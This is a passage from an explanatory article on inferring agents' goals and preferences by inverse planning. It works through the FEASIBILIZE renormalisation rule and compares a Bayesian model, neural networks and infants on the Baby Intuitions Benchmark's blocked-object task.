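# Choosing when the preferred goal is out of reach, and what the choice reveals

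## Background: inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from their observed actions. Psychologists study it as part of theory of mind, the capacity to explain behaviour by mental states such as beliefs and desires. Economists and computer scientists do something similar when they estimate preferences from records of choices. The inference is easy when people could have had anything on offer and took what they liked best. Often some options are out of reach, and then people's choices reveal less about their tastes, or reveal something different.

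In a simple example, an agent, drawn as a shape on a grid, starts each trial some distance from two objects, A and B. It goes to A on eight trials in a row. On the ninth, walls enclose A, and the agent goes to B. It is hard to say what an observer should have predicted on the ninth trial before the agent moved, and what the observer should believe about the agent's preferences afterward.

The agent is the person, animated shape or robot that chooses and acts. The observer is the person or program that watches and draws conclusions. A goal is the object the agent is heading for in a single trial, while a preference lasts across trials. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model built for a set of tests with the same eight-then-one format. The model represents a preference as a vector, written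 θ, of the probabilities with which the agent picks each object as its goal when it can reach all of them. An agent with θ = (0.9, 0.1) sets out for A nine times in ten. θ measures how often the agent goes for A but not how much it cares, so an agent that mildly favours A but always acts on it has the same θ as one that is desperate for A.

### From a path to a goal

Suppose the observer has watched only the first step or two of a trial and wants to guess the agent's goal. It can use Bayes' rule to combine its earlier beliefs with what it has just seen. The prior is the probability it gave each goal before the step. The likelihood is the probability that the agent would take that step if it had that goal. Multiplying the two for each goal, and dividing by the total so that the results add to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability the observer should now assign to each goal.

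An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, five steps from goal A at one end and five steps from goal B at the other. An observer initially gives each goal a probability of 1/2. An agent heading for either goal steps towards it with probability 4/5 and away from it with probability 1/5. If the agent steps towards A, the prior times the likelihood is 1/2 × 4/5 = 0.4 for A and 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1 for B, so the posterior for A is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A second step towards A raises it to about 0.94.

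The 4/5 and 1/5 have to come from somewhere, and inverse planning supplies them. The observer assumes that the agent plans sensibly, works out what a sensible agent would do for each possible goal, and then reasons back to the goal that best explains the path. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed this as a framework for goal inference in 2007. "Sensibly" cannot mean "perfectly", because then a single wasted step would rule out the true goal for good. Models in this tradition therefore usually let the agent err, and they do it with the softmax rule:

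$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *a* is a move available to it, and *Q(s,a)* is the value of making that move and then following the best route. On a grid with fixed costs, Q is minus the total cost of reaching the goal this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the cost at 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. The parameter β sets how closely the agent follows these values. At β = 0, every move is equally likely. As β grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the best move, and at infinity it always does.

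In the corridor, a step towards the goal leads to a total cost of 5, and a step the wrong way leads to 7, because the agent has to undo it. The odds of the right step are therefore e^(2β) to 1. A β of about 0.69 makes the odds 4 to 1, which gives the 4/5 and 1/5. At β = 0.2, the lowest value that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow, the split is only about 60 to 40, and the agent's first step would raise the observer's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of to 0.8. The path of an agent that wanders is weak evidence of what it wants, so their observer also starts out unsure of β and learns it over the trials alongside the preference.

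The formula above treats the randomness in an agent's choices as mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how economists reach the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes its best option but responds to factors the observer cannot see, so its behaviour only looks random. (They write the amount of noise as σ, which is 1/β here.) The difference matters when an agent passes over the thing it usually takes, because the choice is a mistake under the first interpretation but has a reason the observer missed under the second.

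*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested how well this describes human observers, using short animations of a student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican most, Korean next and Lebanese least. His final choice alone would have put Korean first, but viewers ranked Mexican first, even though that truck never appears, because only the hope of finding it explains his detour.

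The model produced the same judgement. Across 73 such scenarios, its estimates of the student's desires correlated with people's average ratings at r = 0.91, against 0.75 for a version that ignored the effort of walking and 0.62 for a rule that mapped movement directly onto desire. The 0.91 figure slightly overstates how well the model matched people's ratings. The scenarios fell into seven broad types, and people's ratings of desire varied mostly between types. Once the analysis controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios barely correlated with the ratings (r = 0.07). Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios that made no sense for a rational agent. The result supports the view that people draw the same broad distinctions as inverse planning, at least when the agent behaves reasonably.

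### From repeated choices to a preference

The corridor observer began with no opinion about A and B, but it should have one after eight trials. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it form one by putting a prior on θ itself. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a list of probabilities. It is flat, so every possible θ is equally plausible before the first trial.

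With this prior, Bayes' rule reduces to counting. Count how often the agent has chosen each object, add one to each count, and divide by the total:

$$P(\text{next goal} = i) = \frac{n_i + 1}{N + G}$$

where *n_i* is the number of past choices of object *i*, *N* is the number of choices altogether and *G* is the number of objects. Before any trial the answer for A is 1/2. After one choice of A it is 2/3, after two it is 3/4, and after eight it is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 9/10. B, with no choices at all, gets (0 + 1)/10 = 1/10. The added ones keep B from falling to zero merely because the agent has not picked it yet.

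The figure 9/10 estimates the probability that the agent will choose A on the next trial, averaged over the observer's uncertainty about how strongly the agent prefers A. The observer's confidence that the agent prefers A at all is much higher. Under the flat prior, the chance that θ gives A more than half the probability is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or about 99.8 per cent.

The exact figure also depends on the prior. Adding five to each count instead of one would give 13/18, or about 0.72, from the same eight trials, because it represents a firm initial belief that the agent is close to indifferent. The agent's behaviour does not determine which number to add. The rule also assumes that θ stays fixed across trials and that the agent could have gone to either object on every counted trial.

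We can now combine the two calculations, using 9/10 and 1/10 as the prior for the ninth trial. If the observer hasn't noticed the wall and the agent takes a step towards B, the products are 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.08 for B, so A is still more likely, with a probability of 0.69. After a second step towards B, the probability of A drops to 0.36. The observer is surprised and attributes the steps to a rare change in what the agent wants, when they are an ordinary response to the wall.

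### Rewards instead of goals

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same backward reasoning to reward functions. In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The right function is obvious for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but not for cleaning a table. In 2000 Ng and Russell proposed using examples of good behaviour to infer the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Ramachandran and Amir recast this in 2007 as Bayesian inference, with a prior over reward functions and a softmax likelihood. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

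The two methods overlap heavily. According to *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), they differ in that inverse planning also models mental states and processes other than reward. This can be necessary, since no reward function explains the lunch-hunting student's detour unless he also had a false belief about where the Mexican truck was.

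Both methods face the problem that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Under the softmax rule, the log odds between two moves equal β times the difference between their Q-values, so behaviour can reveal differences in value but not levels. Eight trips to A fit both an agent that enjoys both objects and one that barely cares for either. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that imply the same behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour once the rules for moving between states change, as they do when a wall goes up around A. Such a change can also help the observer. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer who sees the agent in two sufficiently different environments can recover its rewards up to a constant.

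### Recent uses

Researchers have since extended inverse planning from shapes on a grid to robots. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use it to teach a robot arm household sorting and tidying from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model (a program trained on images and text) proposes candidate intentions, and a motion planner scores how rational the demonstration would have been under each. From a single demonstration, the system recovered the demonstrator's intention 75 per cent of the time, succeeding on the same three of four tasks. Its plans for new scenes achieved the intended result 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the rationality scoring, the three-demonstration figure fell to 10 per cent. Four tasks is a small sample, and missed and dropped grasps caused further failures on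 the physical arm, but the drop from 57 to 10 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to everyday stories in six experiments with 1,554 participants. In one story, two people bite from the same burrito, and readers tend to infer that they are close. Readers infer this less strongly when a knife would have been hard to get, since sharing bites was then the practical way for both to eat. The model reproduced this pattern, and its predictions correlated with average judgements at about 0.99, though averaging over many readers and stories hides a good deal of individual disagreement.

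Both papers state outright that an action is informative only relative to what else the agent could have done. The burrito and robot examples depend on this principle. For the robot's planner, a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct route was open.

### Prediction and inference

That principle bears on the ninth trial in two ways. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, already used their model both to infer an agent's goal and to predict what the agent would do when its constraints changed.

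Prediction means inferring an agent's choice from its preferences. Suppose an observer assigns probability 9/10 to goal A and 1/10 to goal B, then sees a wall block A and must predict where the agent will go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues remove the goals the agent cannot reach and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which raises B's probability from 1/10 to 1.

The observer infers the agent's preferences from what it chooses. The agent has gone to B, and the observer has to decide whether to change its estimates of 9/10 for A and 1/10 for B. If it counts this ninth choice like any other, A falls to 9/11 and B rises to 2/11. If it reasons that the agent had nowhere else to go, perhaps it should leave the estimates unchanged.

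An observer might correctly predict that the agent will move to B, then wrongly conclude from that move that the agent has started to like B. It could also know the agent's preferences exactly and still mispredict the move because it did not see the wall.

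## Removing unreachable options and rescaling the rest

The prediction that the agent will turn to B comes from one step in a larger model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a hierarchically Bayesian theory of mind. The model is hierarchical because the goal an agent adopts on a given trial depends on its lasting dispositions. The observer has to infer both the goal and the dispositions from the agent's movements.

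### From dispositions to movements

Each agent in the model has two dispositions, the preference vector θ and the efficiency β, which is the softmax parameter from the corridor example. The observer has a flat prior over θ and an inverse gamma prior over β, a standard choice for a quantity that must be positive. The settings of the inverse gamma mildly favour efficient agents over random ones. To keep the calculation fast, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow β only five values, from 0.2 to 0.8, each √2 times the one before. Even with β = 0.8, an agent in the corridor steps the right way only about 83 per cent of the time, so the model cannot represent an agent that never makes mistakes.

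In each trial, the model takes the agent and its starting position as given and draws a goal from that agent's θ. It then uses the goal and β to compute a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every situation the agent might be in. The agent follows this policy until it reaches the goal. It is on a grid and can move to any free neighbouring cell (diagonals included), pick up an object next to it, or use a key it is holding on a lock. Each action has only one possible result.

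The last link connects the agent's true position to what the observer sees. The model allows for noise in this link, but the test data give exact positions, so in practice the observer sees everything, including the walls.

The observer infers the goal and β together by applying Bayes' rule to every pair of a possible goal and one of the five β values. Summing the resulting probabilities over β gives the goal posterior, and summing them over goals gives the efficiency posterior.

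The observer tracks each agent separately. If a new shape appears on the ninth trial, the old shape's eight trips to A don't affect the prediction for the new shape, which goes back to 1/2 for each object.

### The FEASIBILIZE step

Normally the goal comes straight from θ. When an agent cannot get to some of the objects, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues insert an operation between θ and the goal, which they name FEASIBILIZE. It sets the probability of each unreachable object to zero and renormalises the rest. Writing *R* for the reachable set:

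$$P(\text{goal} = g) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\theta_g}{\sum_{j \in R} \theta_j} & \text{if } g \in R \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With θ = (0.9, 0.1) and A walled off, only B is left in the sum, so its probability is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Even an agent that picks B once in a thousand trials when A is reachable would go to B with certainty here, because the model includes no other option.

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, with θ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a wall again blocks A. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.4, so B gets 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and C gets 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. B is still three times as likely as C.

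Rescaling is only one way to redistribute A's 0.6. It adds 0.45 to B and 0.15 to C, in proportion to their original shares. An equal split would add 0.3 to each, leaving B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. If C were a close substitute for A, it might receive nearly all of A's share. Rescaling therefore depends on a substantive assumption about how agents choose (Luce's choice axiom), and testing it takes at least three objects. With only two, removing A leaves B with a probability of 1 under any rule.

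The observer does not know θ and has to estimate it from counts. Suppose that on seven trials, with all three objects in reach, the agent went to A five times, to B twice and never to C. Adding one to each count and dividing by ten gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing A gives B 3/4 as before. The observer would get the same result by ignoring the five trips to A, since (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) is also 3/4. So under this model, trips to A don't help the observer predict what the agent will do without A. If the agent had gone to A a thousand times and nowhere else, the observer would still assign probability 1/2 to B and 1/2 to C.

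An observer applying the rule to counts could average over its uncertainty about θ and then rescale the average, or rescale every candidate θ and then average the results. With a Dirichlet prior, both orders give the same answer. This is convenient because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sum θ out of the calculation exactly and never handle individual values of it.

With other beliefs, it matters whether the observer rescales before or after averaging. Suppose an observer thinks θ is either (0.8, 0.2, 0) or (0, 0.2, 0.8), with equal probability. If A is removed, an agent that likes A and never picks C will certainly go to B, while one that likes C will go to B with probability 0.2. The correct probability of B is the average of 1 and 0.2, or 0.6. Averaging first gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and removing A then gives B a probability of only 1/3. A richer prior, such as one in which agents fall into distinct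 types, would therefore require rescaling each candidate separately before averaging.

### What the rule assumes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent is "aware that some objects are out of reach", so it heads for B from its first step. Many real agents discover that a door is locked by trying the handle, and the model doesn't explain their behaviour well. Once A has a prior of zero, Bayes' rule keeps its probability at zero, however many steps the agent takes towards it. The observer has to treat those steps as an inefficient route to B.

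The assumption also covers planning. The randomness in β makes an agent stray from a route, but the routes come from a perfect search, so the agent never overlooks a gap in the wall. In 2025, Zhi-Xuan's *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* presented a method that models people as planning a little at a time and making mistakes as a result. Such an agent could miss an existing route and pass over an object that the FEASIBILIZE step would have kept.

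Another assumption is that reachability is all or nothing, so *R* has no middle ground for an object that the agent might reach with luck. The paper specifies what happens to unreachable objects but gives no test for identifying them. The model already contains most of what such a test needs. To compute the Q-values, it finds the lowest-cost route to the goal from every cell the agent visits, and from the cells next to those, using A* search. This standard method explores the most promising positions first, guided by an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high, such as the straight-line distance. If a wall completely encloses the object, the search runs out of positions to try without finding a route, and a program could then remove the object from the options.

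Planning software can report this outcome. The documentation of JuliaPlanners, a set of planning tools for the Julia programming language, describes a planner that returns a failure when it has exhausted the search space. If it runs out of time or reaches its limit on the number of positions to examine, it returns a partial plan. A program should distinguish these cases, because a search that stopped early has not shown that the object is unreachable. On a small grid, the program can search the whole space.

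A route can include actions other than walking. If a removable barrier surrounds A and the agent can reach a key, it can fetch the key, open the lock and walk in. A then stays in the reachable set, though reaching it takes more actions. Without the key, A is no longer reachable. The grid is also an approximation, because the agents in the test videos move through continuous space. A coarse enough grid could close a narrow gap that the agent would fit through, and the program would then remove an object that the agent could reach.

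Distance has no effect on which goal the agent picks, because the model draws the goal first and finds a route afterwards. Distance affects only the route. With θ = (0.9, 0.1), the probability of choosing A is 0.9 whether A is five steps away or fifty, even if B is right next to the agent. When the last gap on the way to A closes, that probability drops to zero at once. If the rule discounted each object by its distance, the probability would fall gradually as the route grew longer, and would reach zero only when no route was left.

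Some evidence suggests that people take distance into account. The food-truck model of Baker and colleagues matched viewers' judgements less well when it ignored the effort of walking. Ignoring distance does little harm when the two objects are about equally far away. But it could badly mislead an observer when the agent can reach its usual choice only by a long detour, because the observer would still expect the agent to take it.

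Finally, the rule does not change θ. The rescaled vector applies only to the blocked trial. If the wall is gone by trial ten, the agent draws its goal from the original θ again, with A back at 0.9. The model therefore doesn't allow the agent to like A less because it was out of reach, or to like B more after reaching it on trial nine. How the observer should count the trip to B when it updates its estimate of θ is a separate problem. Keeping θ fixed makes the inference simple and seems reasonable for a single blocked trial, but less obviously so for an agent that has lived with the wall for years.

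### When no object is left

If walls enclose every object, the sum in the formula is zero and the rule gives 0/0. The paper gives no value for this case. The rule also gives 0/0 if the agent can reach only B and has θ = (1, 0), because the sum is then just B's probability, which is zero. The flat prior gives an exact zero no weight, so a program that works from counts would never encounter one. But the case matters for interpretation, because an agent with θ = (1, 0) wants A or nothing, and the model cannot represent "nothing".

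The simplest fix is to add staying put to the list of goals, give it its own share of θ, and count it as always reachable. When every object is behind a wall, staying put gets probability 1, so the rule still gives an answer. The program would also need a policy for an agent with this goal (standing still would do) and a time limit, since a trial in the current model ends when the agent reaches its object.

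The repair changes the predictions in ordinary cases too. When the observer counts three options from the start, the earlier agent that went to A eight times out of eight has a predicted probability of 9/11 for A, 1/11 for B and 1/11 for staying put. If A is then walled off, B and staying put get 1/2 each, whereas the original model was certain of B. The even split comes from the flat prior, because watching the agent go to A gave the observer no information about whether it prefers B to staying put.

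An observer can get closer to certainty by assuming that agents rarely stand idle. If it gives staying put a starting weight of 0.1 instead of 1, B's probability becomes 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The observer can also wait until it has seen the agent choose B. Either way, it can confidently predict that the agent will take its second choice only if it believes the agent wants that option at all. In the original model, that belief comes from the short list of options.

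### From beliefs to surprise

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the model for a set of tests for machines from *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021). The tests require a judgment of how plausible the whole ninth trial is, given the eight before it. Goal probabilities alone do not provide this, so the model uses three measures of surprise to convert them into a plausibility score between 0 and 1.

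The goal measure is the largest difference between the observer's goal probabilities at the start of the trial and those at any later moment. The difference is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With two goals, A and B, this equals the absolute change in A's probability. If the observer starts at 0.9 for A and becomes sure that the agent is going to B, the distance is 0.9.

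A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, converts the distance *x* into a plausibility. The paper prints it as 1/(1 + exp(*wx* + *b*)), with fitted values of *w* = −11.81 and *b* = 5.96 for the goal measure. As printed, a negative *w* would make a trial more plausible the more surprising it was, which contradicts the text, so the formula needs a minus sign in front of the bracket:

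$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wx+b)}}$$

With this correction, plausibility is close to 1 for small shifts, falls steeply around *x* = 0.5 and is close to 0 for large ones. The wall makes a large difference to the agent that has gone to A on all eight earlier trials:

| Ninth trial | Starting probabilities (A, B) | Shift | Goal plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A open, agent goes to A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
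| A open, agent goes to B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| A walled off, agent goes to B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The agent ends up at B in both of the last two rows, which differ only in their starting probabilities. FEASIBILIZE does all the removing and rescaling before the agent moves.

Because the measure uses the largest shift, a change of mind counts even if the agent later reverses it. In the corridor, two steps towards B lowered the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.36. If the agent then turned round and went to A, its largest shift would still be 0.54 and its goal plausibility about 0.4.

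The efficiency measure works the same way, with β in place of the goal. If an agent that has always walked straight to its object starts to wander, the observer's estimate of β falls. The measure then passes the largest shift during the trial through its own logistic curve, with a halfway point at about 0.63. An agent that wandered from the beginning causes no such shift, because the observer has learned to expect it.

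The observation measure is meant to detect behaviour that makes little sense under any goal or efficiency the model allows. It takes the log probability of the opening scene, subtracts the log probability of each later observation given everything before it, and keeps the largest result. This curve is much gentler, and its halfway point is at 10, where an observation is about 22,000 times less probable than the opening scene.

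Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted the goal and efficiency curves on 220 synthetic episodes they generated, because the benchmark's training set contains no implausible examples. They set the observation curve by hand because they were concerned that the outliers in their synthetic data might not match those in the real tests.

The model multiplies the three plausibilities, so one low value is enough to make the whole trial implausible. It seems safer to use the product as a score for ranking trials than to interpret it as the probability that a trial is expected, which the paper suggests. The observation curve gives only 0.88 when *x* is zero, so a trial that scores zero on all three measures has an overall plausibility of about 0.88. Multiplying also treats the measures as independent, although a single odd detour can affect all of them.

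The product is weakest at detecting an agent that ignores the wall. With two objects and A walled off, the observer starts with probabilities of 0 for A and 1 for B, and nothing the agent does can change them. The goal measure therefore stays at zero even if the agent walks up to A's enclosure, so detecting this agent depends on the other two measures.

In the corridor, steps towards the walled-off A hardly affect the efficiency and observation measures. Suppose the agent took five direct steps on each of the first eight trials and now takes five steps towards A. The efficiency posterior shifts by only about 0.1, which leaves efficiency plausibility near 0.99. In a longer corridor, ten such steps would shift it by roughly half, and the plausibility would still be above 0.5. The observation measure depends only on the least likely step, and even the most efficient agent the model allows has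 a probability of about 1 in 6 of taking a wrong step. The numbers would differ on the full grid, with its eight directions, but the goal measure would still be zero.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem and expected that no single measure would be enough. They noted that a shift between goals cannot reveal anything when only one goal is possible, and that a shift in efficiency misses an agent that walks efficiently to the wrong object. They left it to later work to test this by removing the measures one at a time and seeing what the model gets wrong.

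## Testing the prediction on machines and infants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their model gets 99.7 per cent of the benchmark's blocked-object episodes right. Other researchers ran the same task on neural networks, which did less well, and on 11-month-old infants, who as a group showed no sign of the expected surprise. An observer can pass the task without predicting that the agent will settle for its second choice, so these results are hard to interpret without knowing what the task requires.

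### The inaccessible-goal task

Each episode opens with eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent always goes to object A rather than object B. The layout of the grid and the positions of the objects vary widely, so the observer cannot predict the agent's choice just by remembering a direction. On the ninth trial, both objects are in new places and the agent goes to B. In one version of this trial, fixed black barriers enclose A on all sides. In the other, the agent could have gone to either object.

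An observer passes if it is more surprised by the version with both objects open than by the blocked version. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi and colleagues label the blocked version a "no-expectation" outcome and require only that the observer have a weak expectation or none. The FEASIBILIZE step makes a stronger prediction, that the agent will certainly go to B. The task also never shows an agent walking up to the enclosure, so it doesn't penalize an observer that would accept this behaviour.

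The two versions show the same choice in different scenes, whereas the benchmark's preference task shows different choices in the same scene. In the preference task, the agent makes eight trips to A in roughly the same spot. The objects then swap places, and the agent goes either to A in its new position or to B in A's old one. Because the scene is the same both times, anything odd about it affects both outcomes equally. In the inaccessible-goal task the scenes differ, so an observer might be less surprised by the blocked version simply because a scene with one reachable object is easier to predict.

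Programs that learn from data train on 28,000 background episodes of four kinds. In the first, an agent navigates around barriers to a single object. In the second, it consistently picks one of two objects right beside it. In the third, only one object is present, and a new agent replaces the old one partway through. In the fourth, the agent uses a key to get out of an enclosure. None of these episodes contains an enclosed object or a choice between two distant ones, and all of them end as expected. A program therefore has to combine what it learned about barriers in one kind of episode with what it learned about preferences in another.

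### How machines score

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks as baselines. Two of them, an MLP and an RNN, learn to predict an agent's next move from examples, a method called behaviour cloning. The MLP processes each moment of the familiarisation trials separately, while the RNN processes the moments in sequence. The third network predicts the next frame of the video. Surprise at a trial is measured as the network's prediction error on the worst-predicted step. A network's score is the percentage of pairs in which the unexpected version produces the larger error, so guessing would give 50.

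Two later systems did better. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames are relevant to the current one. They scored it on both its worst error and its average error over the trial. In *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) built IRENE, a network that represents each frame as a graph of objects and their spatial relations and uses a transformer to summarise the familiarisation trials.

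| System | Inaccessible goal (%) | Preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, MLP | 76.9 | 26.3 |
| Behaviour cloning, RNN | 81.6 | 48.3 |
| Video prediction, RNN | 74.0 | 47.6 |
| Video transformer, average error | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| Video transformer, worst error | 85.5 | 80.8 |
| IRENE | 85.8 | 48.5 |

Bortoletto and colleagues left the Bayesian model out of their comparison. They objected that it makes strong assumptions and has its own definition of surprise, with classifiers fitted to synthetic episodes similar to the test episodes. The networks had no such help. But the 220 synthetic episodes probably matter little for this task. The model's goal plausibility for the trip to B, as calculated earlier, is about 0.01 with A open and about 1 with A blocked. The blocked trial would have to score about a hundred times worse on the other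 two measures combined to reverse that order.

The FEASIBILIZE step matters much more. Without it, the observer would start the blocked trial at 0.9 for A, and the agent's trip to B would shift the observer's beliefs as far as when A is open. The goal measure would then be tied, and the score would depend on the other two measures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no run without the step. They also report no results for the surprise measures used individually, which they hoped to test later. Because the rule was put in by hand, the 99.7 per cent result confirms that the program carries it out correctly on nearly every episode, but is weak evidence that anyone reasons by it.

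Hein and Diepold note that the Bayesian model has another advantage: it receives the exact positions of everything in the scene instead of having to find them in the video. IRENE also gets exact positions, because it builds its graphs from the data files that accompany the videos, but it still scores 14 points lower. So exact positions are not enough to explain the gap.

### What a pass can establish

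IRENE scores 85.8 on the inaccessible-goal task but is at chance on preference, so it apparently predicts the effect of the wall without having learned which object the agent likes. The MLP scores 26.3 on preference, well below chance, because it predicts that the agent will return to the old location, whatever object is now there.

Four simplified observers show how this can happen. Each has watched the agent go to A eight times, and any observer that uses this record gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. An observer's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the agent's action, so surprise is 0 if the observer was certain of the action and grows as the probability falls. The agent goes to B in both versions.

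| Observer | Surprise, A open | Surprise, A blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalises | 2.30 | 0 | Pass |
| Forgets preferences once a barrier encloses an object | 2.30 | 0.69 | Pass |
| Knows only that walls block | 0.69 | 0 | Pass |
| Ignores walls | 2.30 | 2.30 | Tie |

The forgetful observer treats the blocked scene as new and gives each object a probability of 1/2, so its surprise is 0.69. It can pass without understanding that the agent cannot get through the wall. The observer that knows only about walls learns nothing from the eight trials, so it gives each object a probability of 1/2 when both are open and becomes certain of B when A is blocked. Only the observer that ignores walls fails.

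IRENE's results fit the observer that knows only about walls, and retraining it gave further support. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained the network on every combination of the four kinds of background episode. Practice at getting around barriers clearly helped more than practice at recognising preferences. Training on the single-object episodes alone, where the agent never has to choose, still gave a score of about 78 on the inaccessible-goal task, while training on the two-object preference episodes alone gave about 45. Averaged over all the partial combinations, the score was about 80 with the single-object episodes and about 62 without them. The pattern has exceptions, such as the change-of-agent episodes, which involve almost no navigation but gave about 73 by themselves.

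Changes to the network's design support the same conclusion. When Bortoletto and colleagues simplified the part that processes the layout of the scene, the score dropped from 85.8 to 58.1. When they replaced the transformer that summarises the agent's past trials with an older kind of network, the score dropped only to 84.8.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) similarly suggest in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* that the video-prediction baseline may have learned that obstacles block objects and that agents move to objects, which is enough to pass. But Gandhi and colleagues found that the video model still often predicted that the agent would go to the enclosed object, so even this knowledge was patchy. Across the tasks, the baselines tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was closer.

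The video transformer is harder to classify. It scored over 80 on the preference task, so it uses the agent's history to some degree, not just information about walls. But it does not add up evidence as the Bayesian observer does. Hein and Diepold found that it did almost as well on the task after one familiarisation trial as after eight, whereas the Bayesian observer's probability for A would rise from 2/3 to 9/10.

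They also measured the entropy of the transformer's prediction of the agent's position on the last frame. Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain and rises as the prediction spreads out. It averaged 1.47 with both objects open, 1.10 with one blocked, and 0.58 in training episodes that had only one object. If the network had fully discounted the enclosed object, the entropy with one object blocked should have been close to 0.58. The wall only partly reduced the uncertainty, but the network still passed most pairs because passing requires only a difference in the right direction.

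Combining the two tasks rules out some of these observers. An observer that knows only about walls would perform at chance on the preference task, so a system that does well on both tasks must know something about the agent's tastes. But the forgetful observer would pass both, since no barrier encloses anything in the preference task. If it also knew that walls block, it would give B a probability of 1 in the blocked trial, as the renormalising observer does. Only one object is left to choose in that trial, so preferences don't affect the prediction, and the test cannot show whether the observer kept them.

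### A test with three objects

A third object would fix this. Suppose the agent makes the seven familiarisation trips from the earlier example, five to A, two to B and none to C, which gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trips to B are essential because if the agent went only to A, as in the benchmark, B and C would be tied.

The test would have three versions. In one, all the objects are open and the agent goes to B. In the other two, a wall encloses A and the agent goes to B or to C. The four observers would be surprised as follows:

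| Observer | A open, agent goes to B | A blocked, agent goes to B | A blocked, agent goes to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalises | 1.20 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Forgets preferences once a barrier encloses an object | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Knows only that walls block | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ignores walls | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.30 |

An observer should be less surprised by a trip to B when A is blocked than when A is open. When A is blocked, it should also be more surprised by a trip to C than by a trip to B. Of these four observers, only the renormalising one meets both conditions. The observer that ignores walls meets only the second, and the other two meet only the first. Even if the forgetful observer knew that walls block the way, it would fail the second condition, because it would split its probability evenly between B and C.

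B and C should be equally far from the agent. Otherwise, a network that always predicts the agent will choose the closer object could pass by luck. The second comparison also uses the same scene for both choices, so an unusual-looking enclosure cannot determine the result.

Passing would show that an observer removes the blocked object and remembers the order of the others, but not that it rescales their probabilities in proportion. An observer that split A's share equally, leaving B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, would also pass. The two rules differ in how far surprise at C exceeds surprise at B. Under renormalisation, this gap is 1.10 whether or not A is open, because the odds of B to C stay at 3 to 1. Under an equal split, it falls to 0.41 when A is blocked. The benchmark's scoring discards the size of the gap, since it records only which trial in a pair was more surprising.

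### Infants and the blocked object

Stojnić and colleagues showed versions of the benchmark's tasks to 11-month-old infants over Zoom. They measured surprise by looking time, since infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Each infant watched eight familiarisation trials and then both test outcomes, in an order that varied between infants. Every video froze when the agent reached an object, and the trial ended once the infant had looked away for two seconds or a minute had passed. The person timing the looks did not know which trial was showing, and caretakers kept their eyes closed.

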